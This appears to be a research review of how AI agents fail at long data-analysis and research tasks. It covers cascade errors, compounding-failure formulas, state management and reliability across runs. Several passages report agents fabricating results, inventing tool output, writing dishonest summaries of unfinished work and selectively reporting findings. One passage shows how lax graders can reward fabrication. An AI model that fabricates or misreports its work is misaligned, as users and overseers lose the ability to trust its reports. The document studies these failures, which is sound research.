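Training may also encourage agents to hide missing work. Suppose a grader reads only the final report and gives 0.9 points if the work looks complete, but 0.3 if the agent admits that the main calculation failed. If the grader catches a fabricated report with probability *q* and gives it zero, fabrication earns 0.9(1 − *q*) points on average. If the grader caught fewer than two-thirds of fabricated reports, this average would exceed 0.3, and a model trained on these scores would learn to fabricate.

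AutoResearchEval shows that graders can miss a lot. It used an automated grader to score the agents' answers, in addition to the judge that read the files. The grader gave full marks to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's paper with the invented catalogue of passages, and to the chemistry paper in which Claude Opus 4.8 had reported a meaningless contrast.

But these scores came from a test and were not used to train the models. They show that a grader could reward false reports, not that the developers trained with such a grader. The two Claude models could have a low rate of fabrication because Anthropic trained them against it, or because stronger models finish more of the work and so have less to invent.

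The evidence only partly supports the idea that agents fabricate results because their code fails. The idea fits Claude Opus 4.8, which had execution faults in 8 runs, and Qwen3.7-Max, which had them in 44. However, GPT-5 mini had faults in 32 runs and fabricated results in only 6, so failed code is not enough on its own to make an agent fabricate. Gemini 3.5 Flash also departs from the pattern, with faults in 18 runs and fabricated results in 23.

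### No comparison with the files

Fei and colleagues favour the simpler explanation that agents make unsupported claims because nothing makes them check their reports against their files before finishing. The evidence against a claim is usually in the same folder as the report. In the neural network case, the agent could have seen that 596 was wrong by looking up the energy figure in its own results file.

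They expect stronger models to keep making unsupported claims, because models can already catch these claims and only need to be required to do so. The similar totals across the eight systems are consistent with this, but they could also reflect the shared instructions or the judge's quota. In the table, however, Claude Opus 4.8 made claims with no trace in its code or logs in 49 runs, compared with 77 for Qwen3.7-Max, so better models may at least reduce the problem.

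The researchers also trace the failures to a missing "metacognitive loop", meaning the ability to check one's work, revise it and question the method. They attribute this weakness to the models rather than the harnesses, because the same patterns appeared in every combination of model and harness. But their experiment can't separate the effects of the two, because no model ran in more than one harness and six of the eight used Claude Code. To find the cause, researchers would have to run the same model with and without a required comparison, which this study didn't do.

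Comparing the report with the files also has to lead to a correction. The agent that called its own finding "uninterpretable" had noticed the problem but left its abstract unchanged. Fei and colleagues suggest that the harness could refuse such a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim, though checks of this kind may not work in practice. Even a strict comparison would miss some failures, because the files don't always contradict the report. In the simulation of the 400 farmers, the agent had described its method accurately and the numbers matched the code.

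## Why do errors spread when tasks are chained?

Most steps in a long analysis use the output of earlier steps, so a step can be carried out correctly and still give a wrong result because its input was bad. This is called a cascade error. For example, if an agent loses a third of the rows in step 2, the average it calculates in step 9 can be wrong even though the calculation is correct, and checking step 9 alone won't reveal the mistake.

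### The compounding formula

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent of each other, and the agent never repairs a mistake. The chance that it gets all *n* steps right is then

*P* = *p*ⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time has about a 51% chance of completing 33 steps without a mistake, because 0.98³³ ≈ 0.51. Data analysis can easily involve this many steps. *AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) contains 344 collected or generated data tasks, including 102 from a financial technology company. The average solution had 114 lines of code and combined 23.5 kinds of operation, such as handling missing values.

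Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the longest task an agent can complete with a given chance of success *s*:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 34 steps. At 99% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9%, 693 steps. An improvement that looks trivial in a test of single steps can therefore double the length of the tasks an agent can finish.

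The formula is a useful warning about long tasks, but it is a poor predictor of how a particular task will go, partly because steps differ in difficulty. An agent that is 99.9% reliable on 32 steps and 53% reliable on the 33rd also has about a 51% chance of completing every step correctly. Making the 32 easy steps perfect would raise this only to 53%, while making the hard step perfect would raise it to 97%.

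Errors also tend to occur together. In 100 runs of 33 steps each, a 2% error rate per step produces 66 errors. If the errors are independent, about 49 runs contain at least one. If they come in groups of 11, only six runs contain any, but each of those contains 11. The formula would then underestimate how many runs succeed and would not show how badly the others fail.

### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

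The evaluation group METR has measured how agents' success varies with the length of a task, defined as the time it takes a person. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that an agent's risk of failure is the same for every minute of this human time. Success would then fall exponentially with task length, so an agent that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks should succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks.

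If an agent's risk of failing were constant throughout a task, the tasks it completes 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it completes 50% of the time, since ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), they were only a sixth to a quarter as long. Agents therefore failed at short tasks more often than a constant risk would imply.

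Ord withdrew the suggestion in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had used a more flexible curve, *S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*λ*)ᵏ), where *S*(*t*) is the success rate on tasks of length *t* and *λ* sets the time scale. The risk of failure is constant if *k* = 1, falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if it is above 1. The estimates of *k* were around 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people, so Ord concluded that the risk falls.

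But a curve like this can appear even if the risk never falls within any task. Suppose half of all tasks consist of easy steps, which an agent gets right 99% of the time, and half consist of hard steps, which it gets right 90% of the time. It would complete 63% of ten-step tasks and 47% of twenty-step tasks. In the longer tasks, 37% of runs would fail in the first ten steps and only 25% of the rest would fail in the next ten, because most runs that get past step ten are on easy tasks.

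Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the success curves METR uses can't rule out a risk of failure that rises during a task, and suggests using repeated runs to check for one. If the risk is constant, completing a one-hour task twice is as hard as completing a comparable two-hour task once, because both involve two hours at the same risk. If the risk rises during a task, the single two-hour run is harder. In Zhao's model, where *S*(*t*) is the chance that one run of a task of length *t* succeeds, the chance that two runs both succeed is *S*(2^(1/*k*) × *t*). Comparing pairs of runs with single runs therefore gives an estimate of *k*, which is 1 if the risk is constant and greater than 1 if it rises.

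In METR's older data release, runs from separate batches suggested a rising risk for all five leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In the newer release, they suggested this for three of the five leading models with enough data. But the result disappeared for all ten leading models in the newer release when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. The method also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. The data would look the same if longer tasks were disproportionately difficult from the start.

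Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, but these curves don't show whether an agent becomes less reliable as it works. Researchers have to examine individual steps to find that out.

### How often agents repair mistakes

The compounding formula treats every mistake as permanent. If an agent with 98% accuracy per step repaired half of its mistakes, its effective accuracy would be 99%, and its chance of completing 33 steps would rise from 51% to 72%.

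In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) saw something close to this when they examined 1,259 runs of agents using websites and office software. They found 1,403 errors, and the agents recovered from 725 (52%) without help. The recovery rate ranged from 33% to 66% across the four models, although one model did different tasks from the rest. In 172 of the recoveries, the agent showed no sign of noticing its mistake and resolved it by carrying on with the task.

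In one run, an agent searching for flights typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed one step later, because the screen showed the wrong page. Silent errors in data analysis give no such sign, so their repair rate is probably lower than 52%.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

To test whether models become less accurate during a task, Sinha and colleagues made every step equally easy. They gave each model a list of words that each had a number. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of the first group of models, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error.

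Models might make more errors late in a long conversation because of its length or because their earlier mistakes cause new ones. To find out which, researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The largest models were almost perfect when all the earlier answers were correct, so length wasn't the problem. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. This may be because models are trained to continue text, and so continue a pattern of mistakes.

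Models that reason before answering didn't have this problem, even when every previous answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that these models worked out each turn without referring back to their old answers. For the other models, removing old turns from the conversation helped, but telling them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

Reasoning may not fully prevent errors from spreading. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models an incorrect solution to a problem and told them to verify it before writing their own. On a set of difficult competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of the small open model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 19%. GPT-5's fell only from 88% to 82%, and on another set it hardly changed. On a number puzzle, the open models' new solutions resembled the incorrect one even when the models were told it was wrong.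 The effect is much weaker in strong models, but an agent whose context is full of failed attempts may still do better to start again.

A wrong value can also persist without causing any new kind of error. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, process a series of records and number each one. Without interference, it made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval secretly added 10 to one of its numbers, the model correctly added 1 at each later step but continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected it.

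### Long analyses in LongDS-Bench

The best evidence on data analysis comes from *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which has 68 tasks built from notebooks on Kaggle, a website where people share datasets and analyses. Each task is a long session in which a user makes a series of requests, or turns, and there are 2,225 turns in total. On average, a turn depends directly on about three earlier ones, the furthest of which is 11 turns back.

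The researchers tested five models in a ReAct loop. The models wrote Python in a notebook that kept its variables between turns, and they could take up to 40 steps per turn.

| Model | Average accuracy | Average steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.45% | 118 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.50% | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.56% | 170 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.72% | 115 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.97% | 133 |

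Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first tenth of a task and the last. Some of this drop comes from the questions themselves, because later ones can depend on more earlier results, and accuracy also fell as the number of dependencies rose. To separate this effect from that of the agent's own earlier errors, researchers could replace its earlier results with correct ones before asking the late questions, much as Sinha and colleagues did with their running totals.

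The scoring was also strict. A language model compared each answer with the reference and usually marked the whole answer wrong if a single number was wrong. People who checked 450 of these scores agreed with 93% of them. The scores don't measure how large the errors were, because an early mistake that shifts every later figure by 1% loses as many points as one that makes them all meaningless.

### Keeping track of an analysis

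One task is a 36-turn analysis of Netflix's catalogue for a user who wants to find promising markets. These five turns show why it is difficult.

| Turn | What the user wants | What the agent must use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean tables made from the raw files | The raw files |
| 2 | A first set of promising markets | The tables from turn 1 |
| 3 | An explanation of what drove the markets' scores | The markets and weights from turn 2, unchanged |
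| 18 | The result of a different cutoff for long films | The scores from turns 16 and 17, with the new cutoff for this answer only |
| 24 | The effect of a penalty for relying on too few directors | The top markets from turn 23, but the scores from turn 12, before the penalty |

In turn 2, the agent adds the candidate markets to the analysis. In turn 3, it should reuse them without recalculating anything. The change in turn 18 is temporary, and in turn 24 the agent must restore an earlier version of the scores while keeping the current list of markets.

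The last two are easy to get wrong in code. Suppose the agent stored the cutoff as `long_film = 120` and changed it to 100 for turn 18. Unless it changes the value back, turn 19 and everything after it will use 100. Similarly, if the agent overwrote its scores when it added the director penalty, the turn 12 scores are gone. It would have to recreate them, but it might instead use whatever the `score` column now contains.

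The results fit this explanation. Averaged over the five models, accuracy was 44% on turns that created something new, 32% on updates, 29% on temporary changes and 22% on rollbacks. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro got only 33% of the rollbacks right.

### Cascade errors

Xu and colleagues had Codex sort 3,207 wrong answers by cause. Ordinary mistakes in coding, planning or statistics accounted for a minority. Between 52% (GPT-5.4) and 69% (Kimi K2.6) of the failures belonged to three types that arise only in long tasks:

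- In a cascade error, the agent handles the current turn correctly but uses a result that was already wrong.
- In a state management error, the correct result exists but the agent uses a different one, such as the scores with the penalty instead of those without it.
- In a context memory error, the agent forgets a rule from earlier in the session, such as how to sort the results.

Cascade errors were the most common of the three types, and context memory errors were the least common. The agents usually had the information they needed somewhere in the conversation but didn't apply the right version of it. People who labelled 200 of the errors without seeing Codex's labels chose the same label in 81.5% of cases, so the broad pattern is fairly reliable.

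A few mistakes can produce a high share of cascade errors. If an agent makes a mistake in turn 5 and 15 later turns rely on the result, the benchmark records 16 wrong answers, 15 of them cascade errors, even though only turn 5 needs fixing. To decide what to improve, a developer would need a count of only the mistakes that started cascades, which the published shares don't provide.

The shares may also understate how far errors spread. Codex could give cascade as the main cause only if the agent had made no new mistake in the current turn. A turn that started with bad data and also contained a coding error counted as a coding error, even though correcting the code would still have left the answer wrong.

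### Fewer checks in later turns

The agents took about four fewer steps per turn late in a task than early on. According to Xu and colleagues, the agents explored the data and set up their variables at the start, then increasingly relied on what they had built. They checked and refined less, so they were less likely to find an early mistake.

Part of this drop may be harmless, because an agent has to open the files and learn what the columns mean only once. A competent analyst would also need fewer steps later. But the old variables may still be unsafe to rely on.

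Taking more steps didn't make up for this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took about two and a half times as many steps as GPT-5.4 and scored two points lower, though a comparison between different models doesn't show what would happen if GPT-5.4 took more steps. Extra steps can only correct a cascade error if the agent uses them to revisit the earlier work. For example, testing a calculation in turn 24 won't show whether a filter applied in turn 4 was correct.

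### Clearing the notebook

If bad variables cause later errors, deleting them might help. Xu and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.4. Once per task, after 2 to 15 turns, they cleared all variables and intermediate results from the notebook but kept the conversation, so the agent had to rebuild what it needed. They then compared its accuracy on the remaining turns with that on the same turns in the original run.

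The reset improved accuracy slightly when the original run had gone badly or moderately well, but it did substantial harm when the original run had got at least 70% of these turns right. The researchers conclude that a reset can remove errors but also destroys good work.

This is plausible, but chance could produce a similar pattern. Some of the original runs will have done badly or well by luck, and a second attempt at those tasks would tend to score closer to the average, with or without a reset. Repeating the tasks without a reset would have measured this effect. The large loss in the best group is harder to explain by luck alone, and it suggests that an agent can't always rebuild its results from the conversation.

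The reset helps only if the run has already gone wrong, and the user doesn't know whether it has. It deletes all the variables because the agent can't tell the good ones from the bad ones.

### Saving intermediate results

A safer approach is to save each stage's output in a separate file and never overwrite it. In the Netflix task, the agent could write `scores_before_penalty.csv` and `scores_after_penalty.csv`. To roll back in turn 24, it would then open the first file instead of reconstructing 12 turns of work. If it later found a mistake in the penalty, it could restart from the last good file.

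Saving results to files also saves any mistakes in them, so each file needs a short record of how the agent made it: the script, the input files, the number of rows and the definitions used. Without this record, an agent that finds five versions of the scores could easily choose the wrong one. That would be a state management error, and such errors were already common when the results existed only as variables.

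The main evidence for saving results is that the reset harmed good runs, which is only indirect support. A comparison of harnesses gives a further hint, as GPT-5.4 scored 65.55% in Codex and 56.98% in the plain loop on 12 of the tasks. Codex is built for working with files, which may have helped, but the researchers also set it to a high level of reasoning, and 12 tasks are too few to separate these effects.

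### Mismatched formats

Steps can also fail to fit together even when each one is correct. The tasks in *AgenticDataBench* involve 18 file formats, and any conversion between them can lose or change data. The company's tasks commonly replaced missing values with −1, which is harmless if every later step treats −1 as missing. Suppose loans are recorded in thousands of dollars, 90 customers have an average loan of $50,000, and another 10 have no recorded loan. If the next step averages the whole column, it gets $44,900, because it counts the ten missing values as loans of −$1,000.

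Some mismatches stop the program, which makes them easier to fix. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, ran nine models on artificial tasks of up to 32 steps. In 21% of the runs, the model produced at least one output that the harness couldn't read as a valid action, and this became more common as the tasks got longer. The models were mostly small or old, such as GPT-4o mini, so the rate is probably lower for current agents. A harness can reject such an output and ask for another, but it can't reject a −1 unless someone has specified that loans must be positive.

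A program can make that check in one line at the start of a step:

`assert (loans["amount"] >= 0).all()`

If any amount is negative, the program stops with an error message, which the loop handles well. Similar checks can confirm that dates fall within the right years, that each identifier appears only once, and that joining two tables hasn't changed the number of rows. A row count would also have shown that most of the articles had been lost in the news experiment.

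These checks work best if the agent writes them before it sees the result. If it writes them afterwards, it may base them on the table it has, including the table's mistakes. The checks can't catch a wrong value that looks normal, such as a loan in euros in a column of dollars.

### Silent fallbacks

A fallback is an instruction for what the program should do if something fails. For example, an agent might write this code to convert sales from pounds to dollars:

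```
try:
    rate = get_exchange_rate("GBP", day)
except Exception:
    rate = 1.0
```

If the exchange rate service doesn't respond, the program uses a rate of one dollar to the pound. With a true rate of 1.30, sales for the affected days would be 23% too low. The step still finishes and fills the column with numbers, and a check for negative values would pass.

A fallback like this is another hasty repair that turns a crash into a silent error. It is more dangerous in a chain than in a single script because a person may not notice a problem until an odd dip in revenue appears ten steps after the failed conversion. *LongDS-Bench* doesn't count fallbacks separately from other coding mistakes, so it can't show how common they are.

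The remedy is to leave the value blank, count the blanks and pass that count on with the data. The next step can then stop if more than, say, 1% of the rates are missing. Some fallbacks are reasonable, such as using the previous day's exchange rate, as long as the output marks the affected rows.

### Instructions lost from the context

When a harness shortens a long conversation by summarizing it, the summary may omit a rule that later steps depend on. Forgotten rules caused relatively few errors in *LongDS-Bench*, where the agents could still see the earlier conversation. Such errors would probably be more common if the agents had only a summary that omitted the rule.

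Mittal compared full conversations with shortened ones, in which the model received only the recent turns and a brief record of the task. As tasks got longer, success fell faster with the shortened conversations. This seems to contradict Sinha and colleagues, who found that removing old turns helped. The results may differ because the model lost different things. Removing old wrong answers helps, but the model may still need a definition from turn 3 in turn 30, and a harness that shortens the conversation by age alone will remove both.

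Serval's numbering experiment suggests that reminders can preserve essential information. After corrupting the model's count, Serval put a short reminder with the correct number before each message. The model returned to the right count within two steps in all 20 runs. In another test, irrelevant text before every message caused counting errors in 15 of 20 runs, but in none when the reminder was included.

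Longer reminders may not work as well. In all eight runs where Serval repeated the full rules before every record, the model soon began to make mistakes in recognising duplicates. But this result comes from one small model on an artificial task, and repeating the plan every five steps had helped the agents that repaired software. A short list of current values, such as the cutoff for long films and the name of the latest scores file, is still sensible to try first.

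However, the reminder has to be correct. Serval calculated the correct number outside the model. If an agent writes its own list and makes a mistake, the list will repeat that mistake at every step. A program can supply facts such as row counts and file names from the disk, so the agent only has to record the definitions.

### Checking each stage

The compounding formula also shows why the placement of checks matters. Suppose the agent with 98% accuracy and 33 steps has a check that catches 80% of faulty results and never rejects a good one. When the check finds a fault, the agent repeats the work once.

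| Arrangement | Chance of a correct result | Average number of repeated steps |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 51% | 0 |
| One check at the end | 71% | 13 |
| A check after every 11 steps | 80% | 5 |

Frequent checks are more effective here and reduce rework, because a fault in the first stage means repeating 11 steps instead of 33. They also make the fault easier to find. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how accurately language models locate the first error in an agent's run, and their accuracy was 11 to 22 percentage points lower on the longest quarter of the runs. If a check after step 11 passes and the one after step 22 fails, the search covers only 11 steps.

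The calculation assumes that a second attempt is independent of the first, which is often too optimistic. For example, the six medical runs all lost the rows for the same 184 eyes. For the second attempt, the agent needs to know what the check found, such as "5,978 rows expected, 5,794 received", but it should not have the faulty code in its context.

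## Do newer models still fail in these ways?

Newer models misreport their work far less often than those of early 2026, and they handle messy data better. They still draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't support, and the same model can do well in one run and badly in the next. The latest thorough tests of data analysis used models from the summer, such as Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so they don't cover the strongest public models of December 2026, which are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

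### More honest reports

Newer models have improved most clearly in how honestly they describe unfinished work. In one test reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a model has to summarise a coding session in which tests fail and features are missing. According to a summary by the website Digital Applied (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest account 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

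A 4.6% rate still matters to people who use agents often. Over 20 such sessions, a user would have a 61% chance of getting at least one dishonest summary, assuming the risk is independent in each session.

Newer models also invent tool output less often. Earlier Claude models often wrote a command and a made-up result when they had no tool to run it. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on another Anthropic system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview avoided such inventions in 84.8% of test prompts. Opus 4.6 avoided them in only 26.0%, down from 35.1% for the older Opus 4.5, so progress hasn't been steady.

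Tests by other companies also show improvement. When Signal65 asked questions that the supplied documents couldn't answer, Fable 5.1 invented an answer 0.7% of the time, Opus 5 7.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol 10.3%. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate on factual questions fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, this rate is the share for which it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. An agent can look up many facts, so the rate is weak evidence about its analyses, but GPT-6 Astra evidently still guesses a lot.

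Anthropic also examined 886 sessions in which its own staff used Mythos 5 for everyday work. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), another summary of the system card, reports that the model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Anthropic nevertheless rated the model's overall level of misaligned behaviour, which includes deception, as low. Both findings can be true, because a model can present a guess as a fact through carelessness rather than deception.

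### Messy data and hidden traps

Some benchmarks whose questions have a single right answer are nearly solved. Hex's *Introducing DataBench* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 89% on DABstep, a set of about 450 data questions. Adyen and Hugging Face have closed the validated rankings on their *DABStep Leaderboard* to new entries ahead of a second version. Hex also reports that recent entries to the Data Agent Benchmark scored around 85% or more, whereas GPT-5.5 scored 57% when Ma and colleagues tested it in Codex. The entries may rely on software built for that benchmark, so the gap doesn't show how much the models themselves have improved.

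Models score lower on other benchmarks. *DSAgentBench* tests whole data-science workflows on a real computer. The best of the 15 models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 56.7% of the tasks, though that model is now old. Hex's *We had to build new evals for Fable* describes Fable 5 as a step change in difficult data analysis. Fable 5 scored 93.5% on data with recorded definitions of each measure, but only 65% without them.

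Hex, which sells data-analysis software, built DataBench because its customers' questions are vaguer than those in most benchmarks. The 100 tasks concern an imaginary office-supplies company whose data has five columns that could mean "revenue". GPT-5.6 Sol graded each answer three times, and the majority grade counted. Models averaged 75% on ordinary questions, 66% on open-ended tasks, and 54% on ten trick questions with an obvious but wrong answer. Opus 5 scored highest, at its "high" effort setting, and Fable 5 scored 85 out of 100 overall.

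The models were good at finding silent errors in the data. In one task, mobile orders seemed to collapse because the company had renamed the sales channel without updating its old records. Thirty-one of the 32 combinations of model and effort setting discovered the renaming and repaired the trend. By contrast, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had never noticed the damaged contract numbers in the Data Agent Benchmark without a hint.

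Interpretation was harder. One task asked whether orders shipped in several boxes lead to more support requests. Opus 5 did the arithmetic correctly, then concluded that each extra box independently caused more requests. But the warehouse splits orders when stock is short or scattered, and those conditions also cause delays, which could also lead to support requests. The data can't separate these explanations, yet Opus 5 wrote that it had verified the mechanism.

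More computation sometimes made the answer worse. In one Hex task, a customer had paid for a year and cancelled after four days, and the model had to work out when the customer's access would end. At medium effort, Opus 5 correctly answered that access would last the full year. At maximum effort, it checked 916 cancellations and confirmed the rule, but then offered the cancellation date as another possible answer. Fable 5 was the only model that improved consistently with more effort. Hex keeps the tasks private, so outsiders can't check the grading.

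### Forty analyses of one question

When Claude Code analysed news articles in early 2025, it chose one method and presented it as definitive. Newer agents did much better in a comparison with social scientists. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each did the analysis 20 times, with no memory of previous runs. The researchers compared the results with those of 20 randomly chosen human teams.

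Claude Code fitted 1,058 statistical models, about 53 per run, while Codex fitted 359 and the human teams 342. Nearly all of Claude Code's plans included a check that leaves out one country at a time, which none of the human plans mentioned. The agents' analyses were narrower in other ways. Half of the Claude Code runs used the same 13 countries as an earlier study, compared with a quarter of the human teams.

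Codex fitted about as many statistical models as the human teams did, but its models were much more alike. Alizadeh and colleagues compared pairs of models by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of choices the two models share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The median was 0.70 for pairs of Codex models and about 0.45 for pairs of human models. This suggests that Codex's methods were less diverse than the human teams', although the paper concludes that Codex matched the teams' diversity.

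The agents' estimates mostly agreed with the human ones. The most common result in all three groups was no clear effect, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero in 58.5% of the human teams' models, 60.8% of Codex's and 76.8% of Claude Code's. Both agents' estimates differed from the human teams' on an index that combined several attitudes, and Claude Code's also differed on housing and health.

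The final verdicts were much easier to influence than the estimates. In one version of the experiment, the researchers told the agents to select the defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis. The number of Claude Code runs that supported the hypothesis rose from 2 to 18 out of 20, although the share of significantly negative estimates rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%. Codex went from 3 supporting runs to 5.

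Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change to missing decision rules. A decision rule is a criterion, set in advance, for what counts as support, such as at least four of six estimates being negative and significant. Under the new instruction, 8 of Claude Code's 20 plans contained a rule, down from 11. But that drop can't explain most of the change, because having a rule evidently gave little protection. Only 12 runs had no rule, yet 18 supported the hypothesis, so at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule supported it. Under the neutral instruction, none of the 11 runs with a rule did.

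The instruction explicitly asked for selective reporting, so Claude Code was partly doing what it was told. A subtler prompt, which told the agents that they already believed the hypothesis and favoured tougher immigration laws, had little effect. With this prompt, Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 5 runs and Codex in 4.

### Errors that begin in the documentation

Some errors that look like an agent's fault come from the material it works with. Alizadeh and colleagues also had Claude Code and Codex reproduce 72 numbers from a 2014 study of the same question. Both agents matched the published numbers when they had the original program. When they had only a description of the methods, they almost never matched the numbers exactly, but Claude Code got the direction and statistical significance right for 68.6% of them and Codex for 77.8%.

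Many of the remaining errors the researchers inspected came from gaps in the published documentation. For example, the survey used the code 999,996 for people who hadn't given their household income, but neither the paper nor its supplement explained how to handle them or how to sort the survey's education codes into three groups. Different reasonable choices changed the sample by up to about 1,000 people. The published table also had two stars beside a result that should have had one.

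A more capable model would still have to guess such details, as the agents in the medical study had to guess whether a boundary value counted. But it could list its guesses in the report so that readers know which numbers depend on them.

### Six days on an open question

The social science agents started with a clear hypothesis and a prepared dataset. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had to find their own route to an answer. They took the main questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. One project was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data is too different for a prediction model to handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional credit to spend on experiments.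 The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Of the 11 collaborators who had predicted whether the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, nine expected that they would. Helper agents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent had instructions to double-check their work and caught all five.

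Even so, the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They thought the agents' early ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents settled on an approach too soon. In the persona project, the agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods. It saw some positive results from the first and stopped exploring after five hours.

In the other project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests with artificial changes to the data. It then argued that no detector of the intended kind could work, and kept to this conclusion although it had 110 hours left. One reviewer called the argument a "proof by example" fallacy. This agent also stayed with a bad plan, but it had evidence that something was wrong, because its own automated reviewer kept rejecting the drafts. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing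 its claims.

Both agents also lost track of their instructions. Their papers exceeded the nine-page limit, and only one agent used the paid review that the researchers had provided. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this partly to compaction, which can drop early instructions.

GPT-5.6 Sol showed similar weaknesses when it attempted the data project in Codex. It did find a realistic dataset to test its ideas on, which was an improvement. The Opus agents had left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, but GPT-5.6 Sol used up its budget in just over two days and had almost nothing left for writing the paper.

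Two questions are too few to show how often agents would fail at research. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they couldn't just report finding nothing useful. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence. They plan to repeat the work with Opus 5 and Fable 5.

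### The same average, different reliability

An agent's capability is how well it does on average, and its reliability is how much a user can depend on that performance in any one run. Suppose two agents each perform the same analysis five times, and each run gets a score from 0 to 1.

| Agent | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.68, 0.69, 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.014 | 0.02 |
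| B | 0, 0.50, 1, 1, 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Agent A always does a fairly good job. Agent B is perfect in three runs out of five and useless in one. Someone who can recognise a correct answer might prefer agent B, because three attempts would give a 94% chance of at least one perfect result, but anyone else would be safer with A.

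*Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues, 2026) measured both qualities on a simulated supply chain. Some suppliers delivered poor products, but the data had no column for product quality. The agent had to identify the supplier-product pairs at fault from later orders and sales. Its score was the Jaccard similarity between its list and the correct one. The researchers tested 15 combinations of model and reasoning setting, running each 20 times.

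They combined the mean score *m* and the coefficient of variation *v* into a single measure, which they call business utility:

*U* = *m* × exp(−2.25*v*^0.88)

This gives about 0.65 for agent A and 0.18 for agent B. The constants come from research on how strongly people dislike losses, so the formula reflects a preference for steady results and doesn't measure what errors cost a business.

Across all the configurations, the mean score was 0.36 and the mean utility only 0.15. These are four of the results:

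| Model and reasoning setting | Mean score | Coefficient of variation | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2, extra high | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.10 |

GPT-5.4 was more accurate and more consistent between runs than GPT-5.2, so a new release can improve both. The results for Sonnet 4.6 show that more reasoning doesn't guarantee either. Łabędzki and colleagues conclude that instability between runs is the main obstacle to using these agents unsupervised. Clearer instructions hardly changed the overall average, while repeated runs under identical conditions often diverged. However, the study covers one kind of problem, with five runs per condition, and all its models are now out of date.

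A stable average can hide much of this variation. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five repeats of a coding benchmark with GLM-5.1. The overall score averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94, but 16 of the 32 test points switched between pass and fail across runs. The average barely moved because gains on some tasks cancelled out losses on others. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), researchers repeated 50 tasks and found that the outcome varied on 18% of them for the steadiest model and 46% for the least steady.

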